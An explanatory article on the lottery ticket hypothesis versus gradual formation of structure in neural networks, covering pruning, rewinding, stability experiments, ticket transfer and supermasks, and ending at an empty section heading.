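# Where Structure in Trained Neural Networks Comes From: Sparse Subnetworks or Gradual Formation

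## What is being explained, and the two accounts

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the function does nothing useful. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers who look inside a trained network often find organised parts, such as single units that respond to one recognisable thing and groups of weights that together carry out a calculation a person can follow.

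There are two common accounts of where those parts come from. In the first, the random starting weights happen to contain small, promising portions, which training finds and strengthens. In the second, the starting weights contain nothing that works, and training builds the parts step by step from regularities in the data.

### A network of twelve weights

Take a network whose job is to report how far apart two numbers are. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, then a middle or "hidden" layer of four neurons, then one output. A neuron here is a small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if the sum is positive and zero if it is not. (The cut-off at zero goes by the name ReLU. Without some such bend, stacking layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.) Each hidden neuron has two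 incoming weights, u and v, and one outgoing weight, a. The output adds up what arrives:

f(x; θ) = Σₖ aₖ · max(0, uₖx₁ + vₖx₂), for k = 1 to 4

The symbol θ stands for the whole list of weights, twelve in all. The largest networks have hundreds of billions.

Initialization is the choice of starting values, which have to be random. If all four hidden neurons began with identical weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same correction at every step and stay identical. As the textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains, the layer would then behave as if it had a single neuron. Random values prevent this and give each neuron a slightly different starting point, which the first account relies on.

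Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For each example, take the gap between the network's output and the right answer and square it; the loss L is the average over the examples. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists for every weight how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way, and repeats:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

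Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, each step usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing in training is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight at every step, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. Such a complete record is unusual for a question about origins. Biologists, for example, have to infer the ancestors of an eye from fossils. The difficulty is deciding what in the record would count as a part "already being there".

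### Structure, masks and pruning

Suppose training goes well and neuron 1 ends up with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 1. Neuron 2 has incoming weights (−1, 1) and outgoing weight 1, and the remaining six of the twelve weights, which belong to neurons 3 and 4, are close to zero. If the inputs are 5 and 3, neuron 1 computes 2, neuron 2 computes −2 and passes on zero, and the output is 2. If the inputs are 3 and 5, neuron 1 computes −2 and passes on zero, neuron 2 computes 2, and the output is again 2.

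"Structure" here means organisation of this sort, which fits the task and which nobody would expect from random numbers. A feature detector is a neuron that becomes active when a particular property is present, as neuron 1 does when x₁ is the larger number. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes another example, the curve detectors in image-recognition networks. A sparse pattern of important weights is a small set of weights that accounts for nearly all of the network's computation, here six out of twelve. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, as neurons 1 and 2 do when they compute the absolute difference.

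A mask assigns each weight a 0 if it is removed or a 1 if it is kept. Multiplying each weight in θ by its entry in the mask m, written m ⊙ θ, leaves a subnetwork. Removing weights this way is called pruning, and a common method removes the weights closest to zero. In the trained toy network, this method keeps the six weights of neurons 1 and 2, and the output hardly changes.

A network with 12 weights has 2¹² = 4,096 possible masks. One with N weights has 2ᴺ, which is too many to check one by one for any network in use.

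A mask specifies only the positions of weights. Applying the same mask to the starting weights and to the finished weights gives two subnetworks with identical wiring and possibly nothing else in common. The claim that a subnetwork "was there from the start" is therefore trivially true of its positions, but whether it is true in a more interesting sense depends on the values those positions held.

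### The two accounts

Frankle and Carbin (2018) popularized the first account in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network when trained alone. They also offered a conjecture about ordinary training, which they described as untested, that SGD "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". They reasoned that a larger network contains more subnetworks, so one of them is more likely to start out well, which would explain why large networks are easier to train than small sparse ones.

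*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes training on this view as implicitly identifying the subnetworks with good starting weights, strengthening those and damping the rest. The essay adds that the lucky subnetwork has some property that makes it easy to train, but is not already trained. One commenter sums up the broader family of such ideas as "a selection process rather than a construction process".

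The second account, gradual formation, holds that the organisation in the finished network develops through intermediate states, each of which makes the next one reachable. The reasoning is that the starting weights are drawn without using the data, so any fit between them and the task is luck, whereas the gradient depends on the data at every step. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys a line of research built around this idea and describes training as a sequence of formation, competition and abrupt transitions in which a model acquires the algorithms it uses.

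In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, researcher Naomi Saphra argued for studying how language models change during training. She compared this process to evolution. Some traits depend on earlier ones, as a complex eye depends on earlier sensitivity to light, while others, like the human tailbone, have outlived their function. If networks develop in a similar way, a finished one may contain both kinds, and someone who sees only the finished network can easily mistake a leftover for a working part.

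Proponents of both accounts agree that weights change during training and that their starting values matter, since identical starting weights would not work. They disagree about how much of the final organisation the starting weights already contained, and about what it means for them to contain it.

### Four questions in place of one

"Where does it come from?" runs together several questions, and the answers can differ for one and the same network:

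1. Does a suitable subnetwork exist at the start?
2. Does training of the whole network pick that subnetwork out?
3. Does training create something that was not there?
4. What fixes the kind of structure that forms, and what fixes which neurons carry it?

Whether a suitable subnetwork exists depends on what "suitable" means. It might mean that the subnetwork can perform the task without any training of its weights, or only that it would train well if someone cut it out and trained it alone, which is a much weaker property.

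The existence of a good subnetwork also does not show that training selects it. There may be many good ones among the 2ᴺ subnetworks that ordinary training does not use, because it updates all the weights together and need not rely on any particular subset. To establish selection, one has to follow the training of the whole network and show both that the final structure sits in the favoured subnetwork and that it sits there because of the starting weights. The natural test is to change those starting weights and see whether the structure moves.

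Creation also has a difficulty with borderline cases. A precursor is a part of the starting network that is close to a final feature or circuit but does not yet perform its function. When training turns a precursor into that feature or circuit, the process is partly selection and partly construction, so it is more useful to ask how much the precursor had to change.

The last question combines two questions, what kind of structure forms and which neurons it forms in, and separating them removes much of the apparent disagreement. Exchanging neurons 1 and 2 in the toy network, each with all its weights, leaves the function exactly the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) treats this exchange as a standard example of symmetry among weights. Four hidden neurons have 24 possible orderings, and nothing in the data favors one over another. So if neuron 1 rather than neuron 3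 ends up active when x₁ is larger, the cause has to be something random, such as the initial weights or the order of the examples. Yet the data and the shape of the network might make it practically certain that *some* neuron ends up active in that case. It can therefore be correct both that the initialization determined where the structure formed and that the data determined what kind formed.

Researchers take a position on what needs explaining, whether they mean to or not. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that anyone who studies a phenomenon across several random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws) treats the details of each seed as noise. That makes sense for studying why networks develop a certain mechanism, but not for studying why the mechanism ended up in particular neurons.

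### One finished network, two histories

Pruning is the usual evidence that a small part of a network does its computation. Here are two invented histories of the toy network that end with the same weights. Each entry lists a neuron's two incoming weights, then its outgoing weight.

| Hidden neuron | Start, first history | Start, second history | Finish, both histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, −0.7), 0.55 | (0.9, 0.7), 0.55 | (1, −1), 1 |
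| 2 | (−0.6, 0.9), 0.41 | (0.6, 0.9), 0.41 | (−1, 1), 1 |
| 3 and 4 | near zero | near zero | near zero |

Pruning either trained network gives the same mask, the same six weights, and the same correct answers. The next step is to apply that mask to the starting weights.

In the first history, the six weights already give a crude measure of distance. For inputs 4 and 4 the output is about 0.9 instead of 0, and for 8 and 0 it is about 4 instead of 8. The values are poor, but every sign is right and the output grows with the gap between the inputs. This crude measure is a precursor, which training mostly enlarges.

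In the second history, the same six positions give about 6.0 both for the inputs 5 and 3 and for 4 and 4. Because every weight is positive, the subnetwork computes roughly three quarters of the sum of its inputs, as long as neither is negative. Training has to reverse the signs of two weights to make the subnetwork measure a difference, which no part of it did beforehand.

So the fact that a finished network can shrink to a small part does not show when that part formed.

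Neurons 3 and 4 stay near zero throughout, so in both histories the six weights would follow almost the same path if they trained alone. Both starting networks therefore contain a subnetwork that trains well by itself, even the one whose subnetwork began by adding its inputs. In that network, a trainable subnetwork existed at the start, and training also created something that was not there. The initialization may even have determined which neuron took which role, since in the second history neuron 1 begins with a slight lean towards x₁ and neuron 2 with a slight lean towards x₂.

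Another complication is that a mask chosen using the results of training carries some of what the network learned back to the starting network. In the toy example, the mask came from looking at the finished weights, which training had fitted to the data. Frankle and Carbin likewise say they uncover their subnetworks "through heavy use of training data".

In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra distinguishes *how* a model works from *why* it works that way. She says most of her colleagues try to learn how a model works by studying it at the end of training. A complete description of the finished toy network would explain how it works, but would not help determine which of the two histories produced it.

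### Gradual does not mean slow

"Step by step" suggests something that creeps along at an even pace. Gradual formation makes no such promise, and an even smaller network shows why. Give it one input, two weights in a row and no cut-off, so that the output is a·b·x, and train it to return x unchanged. The product p = ab has to reach 1. With suitably scaled inputs the loss is ½(1 − p)². Let the steps of gradient descent shrink until the motion is continuous, a limit that goes by the name gradient flow. The weights then obey

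da/dt = b(1 − p) and db/dt = a(1 − p)

and if a and b start out equal, the product obeys

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

While p is tiny, it grows very slowly. The larger it gets, the faster it grows, until it levels off near 1. If both weights start at 0.01, p starts at 0.0001 and takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, then only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. If the starting weights are ten times smaller, p takes another 2.3 units to reach 0.1, but the climb from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 2.2. On a chart of a long run, the climb looks like a sudden jump, even though p passes through every value in between. According to Simon and colleagues, such sharp transitions are characteristic of deep linear networks, which are networks without cut-offs, like this one.

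A phase change, meaning a rapid change within a short stretch of training, is therefore poor evidence that training found a ready-made part. The curve from the small equation fits both accounts equally well. Someone who favours selection can describe p as a tiny correct piece that training amplified, since its sign was right from the start, while someone who favours formation can describe it as a working connection built up from almost nothing.

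Biderman and colleagues warn that smooth curves can also mislead. The loss people usually plot is an average over many kinds of example, so if a model acquires a hundred abilities abruptly, each at a different time, the average still falls smoothly.

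## Subnetworks that train well on their own

Watching a network train does not show which of the two accounts is right, but an experimenter can also cut a subnetwork out of the starting network, train it without the other weights, and measure how well it performs. The lottery ticket hypothesis is a claim about the outcome of this experiment.

### The hypothesis

Take a dense network, meaning one with all its weights in place, and train it from random starting weights θ₀. Keep some examples aside and measure the loss on them as training goes on. This validation loss usually falls, reaches a minimum, and then rises as the network begins to fit accidents of its training examples. Suppose the minimum comes at step j, when the network classifies a share a of a separate set of test examples correctly. Then train the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀ in the same way, holding the removed weights at zero, and write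 j′ and a′ for its results. Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that there is a mask m for which

j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a and ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

Here ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the whole network. A subnetwork that meets all three conditions is a winning ticket. It has far fewer weights than the whole network but learns at least as well in no more steps, provided its weights start from their original values.

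A separate literature studies the stronger claim that some subnetworks perform the task without any training of their weights. The hypothesis does not specify how to find a ticket.

### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin's search procedure starts from the end of training and works backwards:

1. Draw random starting weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
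4. Rewind every surviving weight to its saved value in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when it is small enough.

Step 4 is new. In ordinary pruning, the remaining weights keep their trained values and train a little longer, but step 4 resets them to their initial values. In the first history of the toy network, for example, neuron 1's incoming weights would go from (1, −1) back to (0.9, −0.7).

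Each round leaves 80% of the weights, so n rounds leave 0.8ⁿ of them. Seven rounds leave 0.8⁷, or 21.0%, and fifteen leave 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%. The figures in the paper are 21.1% and 3.6%, and the small difference comes from the output layer. Their first test network was LeNet, an old design for recognizing handwritten digits in a standard collection called MNIST. It has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights, and the last 1,000 of them, which feed the output, lost only 10% per round. After seven rounds that leaves

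265,200 × 0.8⁷ + 1,000 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 56,100 weights

which is 21.1%. After fifteen rounds about 9,500 remain, or 3.6%.

The subnetwork with 21.1% of the weights remaining reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the whole network. Accuracy peaked when 13.5% remained, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the original. With 3.6% remaining, the subnetwork had about 9,500 weights and matched the speed and accuracy of the whole network, which had 266,200. Three small convolutional networks (networks that slide the same small set of weights across an image) gave similar results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster than the whole networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

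Finding a small network by iterative pruning takes a lot of computation because each round means training again from the beginning. Frankle and Carbin said they used only small datasets because each trial required 15 or more trainings in a row.

### Wiring and starting values

A ticket consists of a mask and a set of starting values, and its success could be due to either. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask of each LeNet ticket and drew new random weights, repeating this three times per ticket. With 21% of the weights left, the tickets reached their lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the subnetworks with new weights and ended half a percentage point more accurate. The subnetworks with new weights had already fallen behind the whole network at that size, whereas the tickets did not fall behind until only 2.9% of the weights remained.

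The other control scrambles the mask. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues ran both controls on several networks in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). The table gives test accuracy in percent, with all surviving weights rewound to initialization. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are deeper convolutional networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. "Warmup" means the learning rate starts near zero and rises gradually to its full value.

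| Network | Weights kept | Whole network | Ticket candidate | Same mask, new weights | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 3.5% | 98.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 96.7 |
| VGG-16, warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| VGG-16, standard | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| ResNet-20, standard | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.6 |

For LeNet, the mask and the weight values both help. The error rate rises from 1.8% to 2.5% when the right mask gets new weights, and to 3.3% when the mask is random. Frankle and Carbin had found the same order for LeNet, but in their convolutional networks a random mask did about as well as the right mask with new weights. They suspected that the position of the MNIST digits explains the difference. The digits are centered in the image, so connections to the edge pixels are nearly useless, and a mask that drops them has an advantage over a random one.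 A convolutional network uses the same weights across the whole image, so it has no such connections to drop.

Size alone does not seem to explain why the tickets' starting values work well. Surviving weights in LeNet's later layers tended to start out large, but drawing new values from the survivors' distribution helped little, and removing the smallest weights before any training did worse than keeping the ticket's mask with new weights. The exact values do not matter much either. When Frankle and Carbin added noise to the tickets' starting values, noise half as large as the original spread barely changed accuracy. Even with noise three times as large as the spread, the tickets still did better than fresh weights.

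The tickets don't seem to start close to their final state. When the full network was trained, the weights that later formed the ticket moved further than the others. Frankle and Carbin noted that the pruning rule may be partly responsible, because it favours weights that grew. Still, a "well-initialized" LeNet ticket is one that learns easily but has most of its learning left to do.

### The objection from fresh weights

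In the two "standard" rows of the table, the original starting values give no advantage. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) raised this objection in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, when the hypothesis was new.

Most of the evidence in "Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning" concerns structured pruning, which removes whole channels (blocks of weights that act as a unit) and leaves a smaller ordinary network. Such networks usually did not benefit from inheriting trained weights. A VGG-16 pruned this way reached 93.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after further training of its inherited weights, and 93.78% when trained from fresh random weights with the same amount of computation as the large network. Results were more mixed for the pruning of individual weights, the kind that produces lottery tickets. Networks trained from fresh weights mostly matched those with inherited weights on CIFAR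 but were less accurate on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A ResNet-50 that had lost 60% of its convolutional weights scored 76.09% on ImageNet with inherited weights and 74.91% from scratch.

Inherited weights have already been trained, whereas a ticket uses the original untrained values, so Liu and colleagues also tested tickets directly, at two learning rates. With 80% of VGG-16's weights removed and an initial learning rate of 0.01, the ticket scored 92.75% and fresh weights scored 92.07%. At 0.1, the usual rate for these networks, the scores were 93.74% and 93.72%. The original values therefore helped only at the lower rate, where both scores were worse, and the ticket trained at that rate scored below fresh weights trained at the higher one.

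Frankle and Carbin replied that sparsity matters too. They confirmed that VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG-16, could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from new starting values. When more weights were removed, the starting values affected how well it trained. With warmup, they found winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights left, and these did much worse when given new starting values.

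The reply holds only in part. In the warmup row of the table the ticket leads fresh weights by 2.5 points. In the standard row, the same network at the same extreme sparsity shows no lead, so heavy pruning does not restore the advantage unless the early learning rate is gentle as well. Liu and colleagues were right about tickets rewound to initialization under ordinary training settings. (Their broader case against inherited weights has aged less well. According to *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020), several newer pruning methods did outperform retraining from random weights.)

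### Rewinding to a later step

The failure was clear on larger problems. When Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues rewound a pruned ResNet-50 to initialization and trained it on ImageNet, it reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 73.4% with new weights and 73.1% with a random mask. All three results were more than two percentage points below the unpruned network. Warmup did not always solve the problem, since Frankle and Carbin had found no warmup setting that produced winning tickets in ResNet-20 at its original learning rate.

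Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) fixed this in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* with a small change to step 4 of the procedure. They rewound the surviving weights to their values at an early training step k instead of step 0. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, k = 100 was enough, about a seventh of one pass through the training images. ResNet-20 needed k = 500. Both subnetworks then did better than the whole network without any change to the learning rate. On ImageNet, rewinding to 4.4% of the way through training gave a ResNet-50 that was 70% smaller and lost no accuracy.

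Let θₖ be the network's weights at step k. Under the revised hypothesis, if the whole network needs T steps to reach accuracy a, then there is a step k much smaller than T and a mask m such that the subnetwork m ⊙ θₖ, trained alone, reaches at least accuracy a in at most T − k further steps.

During the first k steps, every weight in the network trains, including those later pruned. By step k, the surviving weights have changed in response to the data and to one another, so they are no longer random. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues therefore stopped calling these subnetworks "winning tickets", which must train well from their initial values, and called them "matching" subnetworks. Other researchers often use "ticket" for both. Whatever makes a rewound subnetwork trainable may have been present in the random weights or may have formed during the early steps, so the result is compatible with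 both accounts.

### What changes in the early steps

An experiment on whole networks gave an answer to why a few hundred steps matter. Researchers trained a network to step k, made two copies, and finished training both. Each copy saw the examples in a different random order, with different random croppings or flips of the images. The experiment tested whether this training noise, the only difference between the copies, led them to different solutions.

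Comparing the final weights one by one would be too strict, since small differences are certain. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the straight line between the two results, θ_A and θ_B. Every point on that line is a network:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α from 0 to 1

Error was measured at 30 points along the line between the two solutions. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average error of its two ends. If the barrier is near zero (up to two percentage points was allowed), the two solutions are linearly mode connected, and the network at step k is stable to training noise.

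The toy network shows how two good solutions can fail this test. In one copy, neuron 1 has incoming weights (1, −1) and neuron 2 has (−1, 1); in the other, these weights are swapped. Both copies compute the distance between the inputs exactly. Halfway along the line, all four incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 whatever the inputs are. A large barrier can therefore mean either that two runs learned the same computation with its parts in different neurons, or that they learned different computations.

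Only LeNet was stable from the start. In the larger networks, copies made at initialization ended up with barriers as high as random guessing. Every network became stable later on, and the pruned subnetworks generally did so sooner:

| Network | Whole network stable from | Pruned subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | initialization | initialization |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
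| VGG-16 | step 1,000 (1.5%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

An epoch is one pass through the training examples. Inception-v3 is another ImageNet classifier. Two copies that start later have less time to drift apart, which might have produced the effect by itself. To check, the team trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps regardless of k, and the results were indistinguishable.

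At the extreme sparsities tested, the subnetworks matched the whole network only when they were stable, which connects stability to lottery tickets. LeNet's subnetworks were stable and matching at step 0. So were those of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 with warmup or a low learning rate, settings that Frankle and Carbin had picked because they produced tickets. In the other cases, the subnetworks became stable and matching at about the same rewinding step.

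The pattern holds only within a range of sparsities. With more than 80% of its weights left, ResNet-20 has so much spare capacity that even a random mask gives a matching subnetwork. With less than 13.4% left, none of the rewinding steps tested gave one. Between those limits, only magnitude pruning worked. For VGG-16 the limits were 16.8% and 1.2%. Stability and success went together, but the experiment did not change one while holding the other fixed, so it does not establish the cause. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) repeats the hypothesis that the pruned network already lies in the valley of low loss where the whole network ends up. That would explain why the early steps matter, because until the whole network has settled on a valley, a mask taken from the end of one run may not suit the next.

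### One starting point, many tickets

If the outcome is not yet determined at initialization, a given starting network may not have a single winning ticket. To test this, Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, fixed five sets of starting weights and ran iterative pruning five times on each, letting the training noise vary. They used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, with images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

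Each run gave a different mask. Two masks from the same starting weights overlapped about as much as two random masks of that size. The starting values of the weights also had little correlation with their final values in the ticket. When Grosse and Backes fixed part of the randomness in training, the overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on different datasets. They concluded that a starting network contains a distribution of capable subnetworks rather than a single winning one.

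The study trained its networks for only 15 epochs, and the small networks were already losing accuracy at the pruning levels used for the main mask comparison, so some of these "tickets" would fail the strict definition. To check that two tickets were not the same network with its neurons reordered, the study confirmed that their outputs differed, but this rules out only exact copies. The main finding still agrees with the stability experiments. The same starting weights can lead to different solutions, each with its own mask, so the subnetwork that the procedure finds depends on the order of the training examples as well as the initialization.

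Each run yields its own ticket, but a ticket can be useful beyond the run that produced it. In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) found tickets on one image dataset and trained them on another, using six datasets and two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. Tickets from the two largest datasets, ImageNet and Places365, performed nearly as well as tickets found on the target dataset itself. Tickets from CIFAR-100 transferred better than tickets from CIFAR-10. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so variety in the source data helps as well as quantity. VGG-19 tickets also worked with a different training algorithm from the one that produced them.

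Some of what makes a ticket trainable is therefore general to photographs, not specific to one task. Whether this general part was present at initialization is less clear. Morcos and colleagues rewound to an early training step in all their experiments, so an ImageNet ticket combined weights already partly trained on ImageNet with a mask from the end of training. Either could have carried over something learned from the source images.

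Transferring tickets between networks of different depths worked when the depths were close. *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) describes moving tickets from shallower residual networks into the 32-layer ResNet-32. When a ticket from ResNet-20 was trained twice, the two results were nearly connected, with accuracy dropping by at most 8.72% along the line between their trained weights. For tickets from ResNet-14, accuracy dropped by as much as 69.72% along that line, and the trained networks were also less accurate.

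### Finding tickets without the full search

A ticket that takes fifteen training runs to find does not reduce the total amount of training. Researchers have therefore tried several methods of choosing the mask at initialization, before any training. Three well-known methods, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, give each weight a score based on its value multiplied by a gradient. The score estimates how much some quantity, such as the loss, would change if that weight were removed. The methods then remove the weights with the lowest scores.

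Pruning methods that score weights at initialization treat each weight as though all the others would stay. In the two-weight network a·b·x, removing a makes b useless, but a score for b alone can't account for that. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) attribute much of the methods' poor performance to this flaw. The methods also fail a basic check, because shuffling the mask within each layer doesn't reduce the trained network's accuracy. They evidently provide useful information about how many weights each layer should keep, but little about which ones.

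Concrete Ticket Search looks for the whole mask at once. It freezes the network's weights and gives each one a probability of being kept. Gradient descent then adjusts these probabilities, with a penalty that holds the expected number of weights kept to a target. In the most successful version, the search minimizes the difference between the outputs of the pruned and unpruned networks. The most probable weights are then kept, and the resulting subnetwork is trained normally.

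With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, the subnetwork found by the new search reached 80.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.90% for iterative pruning with rewinding and 70.18% for the best of SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. The new search took the equivalent of 320 epochs, and iterative pruning took 3,058. With only 0.7% of the weights left, the new search reached 74.0% and iterative pruning 68.3%. Its accuracy advantage over iterative pruning is clearest at such extreme sparsities. These subnetworks are accurate for their size, but they are not winning tickets in the original sense, because none comes near the roughly 92% that the whole network can reach.

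These figures also depend on some dense training. For ResNet-20, the search begins 7.5 epochs into a run of 160, because Arora and Teuscher wanted to start after the unstable early phase. To run the usual controls, they also built a version that searches the untrained random weights. Drawing new weights or shuffling the masks made its results worse, especially at high sparsity, so this version does find something specific to the initial values.

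### Tickets in language models

Language models follow the same pattern, with an even later starting point. Large language models are usually Transformers, which have a mechanism that lets each word draw on the others. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025), summarizing earlier work, notes that researchers found tickets in Transformers by rewinding to weights from several iterations into training, rather than to initialization as in the original work. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) notes that others started later still, looking for tickets in the language model BERT after it had finished its general training on text.

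The most recent result concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a further stage of training in which a program checks a language model's answers (to mathematics problems, for instance) and rewards correct ones. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pretrained language models contain many sparse subnetworks suitable for this stage, and that a random choice of parameters reliably gives one if it includes enough parameters. This differs from the original picture, in which a ticket was a rare lucky draw and, in small image networks at high sparsity, did clearly better than a random mask. But pretraining has already extensively adjusted all of the language model's weights, so the result is not evidence either way about whether its initial random weights contained a ticket.

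*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) states that sparse subnetworks that match the whole network "often exist" and often need a suitable initialization. Experiments roughly support this cautious claim about existence. Small networks, and some larger ones trained with a low early learning rate, contain trainable subnetworks at initialization. Under standard settings, researchers have found them in larger networks only after the whole network has trained for a while.

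## Subnetworks that work without training

A winning ticket still needs training, but some subnetworks classify images well with every remaining weight at its random starting value. These may be the clearest case of structure that was there from the start, depending on where the mask comes from.

### Signs matter more than sizes

Frankle and Carbin found that tickets train worse when their surviving weights get new random values. To learn which property of the original values matters, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) replaced them in three ways in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They drew new values from the original distribution, shuffled the surviving values within each layer, or set every surviving weight to plus or minus a constant (the standard deviation of its layer's starting weights).

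With random signs, all three replacements did worse than the original values. All three improved when each weight kept its original sign, and constants with the original signs did about as well as the original values. The sizes of the starting weights therefore matter little. Zhou and colleagues suggested that it is hard for training to move a weight across zero.

This would also explain why tickets tolerate so much noise in their starting values. If weights and noise both follow a bell curve, noise half as large as the weights' spread flips only about 15% of the signs. Noise three times as large as the spread flips about 40%, still fewer than the half that are wrong in fresh weights. The evidence comes from small networks, though: LeNet on MNIST and three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

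### Supermasks

When Zhou and colleagues froze pruned weights at their starting values instead of setting them to zero, the tickets generally did worse, except after heavy pruning. They suspected that zeroing helps because magnitude pruning mostly removes weights that shrank during training, and setting these to zero moves them further in the same direction. To test this, they set only the pruned weights that had shrunk to zero and froze the other pruned weights at their starting values. These networks matched ordinary tickets after light pruning and beat them after heavy pruning.

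If masking has some of the same effect as training, a mask alone should improve an untrained network. An untrained LeNet classifies about 10% of MNIST digits correctly, which is chance. Applying the mask from ordinary magnitude pruning, with the surviving weights reset to their starting values, raises this to nearly 40%. Zhou and colleagues called a mask that lifts an untrained network above chance a supermask.

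They improved on this with another simple rule, which keeps weights that are large after training and have the same sign as they did at the start. They also learned masks directly by freezing the weights and training the probability of keeping each one, as in Concrete Ticket Search. The table gives the best test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Simple rule, starting weights | Simple rule, signed constants | Learned mask, starting weights | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
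|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 79.3 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 39.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

The paper's headline figures for the simple rule, 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, come from networks whose starting weights had been replaced by signed constants. With the real starting weights, the rule gives about 79% and 24%, while the learned masks reach 95.3% and 65.4%. "Rescaled" means that the surviving weights in each layer are also multiplied by a common factor to make up for the missing ones.

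The simple rule uses the final weights, so it can be applied only after training the whole network, even though the weights in the final test are untrained.

### A score for every weight

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended mask learning to ImageNet. They suspected that drawing a random mask at every step, as Zhou and colleagues did, makes the gradient too noisy in large networks. Their method, edge-popup, gives each weight a score, and at every step the network uses only the k% of weights in each layer with the highest scores. For the connection from neuron u to neuron v, with fixed weight w and score s, the update is

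s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w

Here α is the learning rate, Z_u is the output of neuron u, and I_v is the total input to neuron v. ∂L/∂I_v is the rate at which the loss changes as that input increases. The product Z_u · w is what the connection adds to the input, or would add if it were active. The connection's score therefore rises when this contribution pushes the input in the direction that lowers the loss. Inactive connections' scores are also updated, so these connections can become active again.

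Ordinary training would change the weight itself by −η · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u. The other rule uses the same error signal, computed from the same labelled images, but changes the weight's chance of staying in the network.

The largest test used a Wide ResNet-50, which has 69 million weights. Edge-popup kept 20.6 million of them and reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. The full Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1% when trained. The subnetwork's starting weights were signed constants, and its accuracy dropped to 67.95% when they were drawn from a normal distribution instead.

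On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the method kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attributed this to the number of possible subnetworks, which is largest when half the weights are kept. Wider random networks also gave better results when the number of kept weights stayed fixed, so having more subnetworks to choose from helped by itself.

### The strong lottery ticket hypothesis

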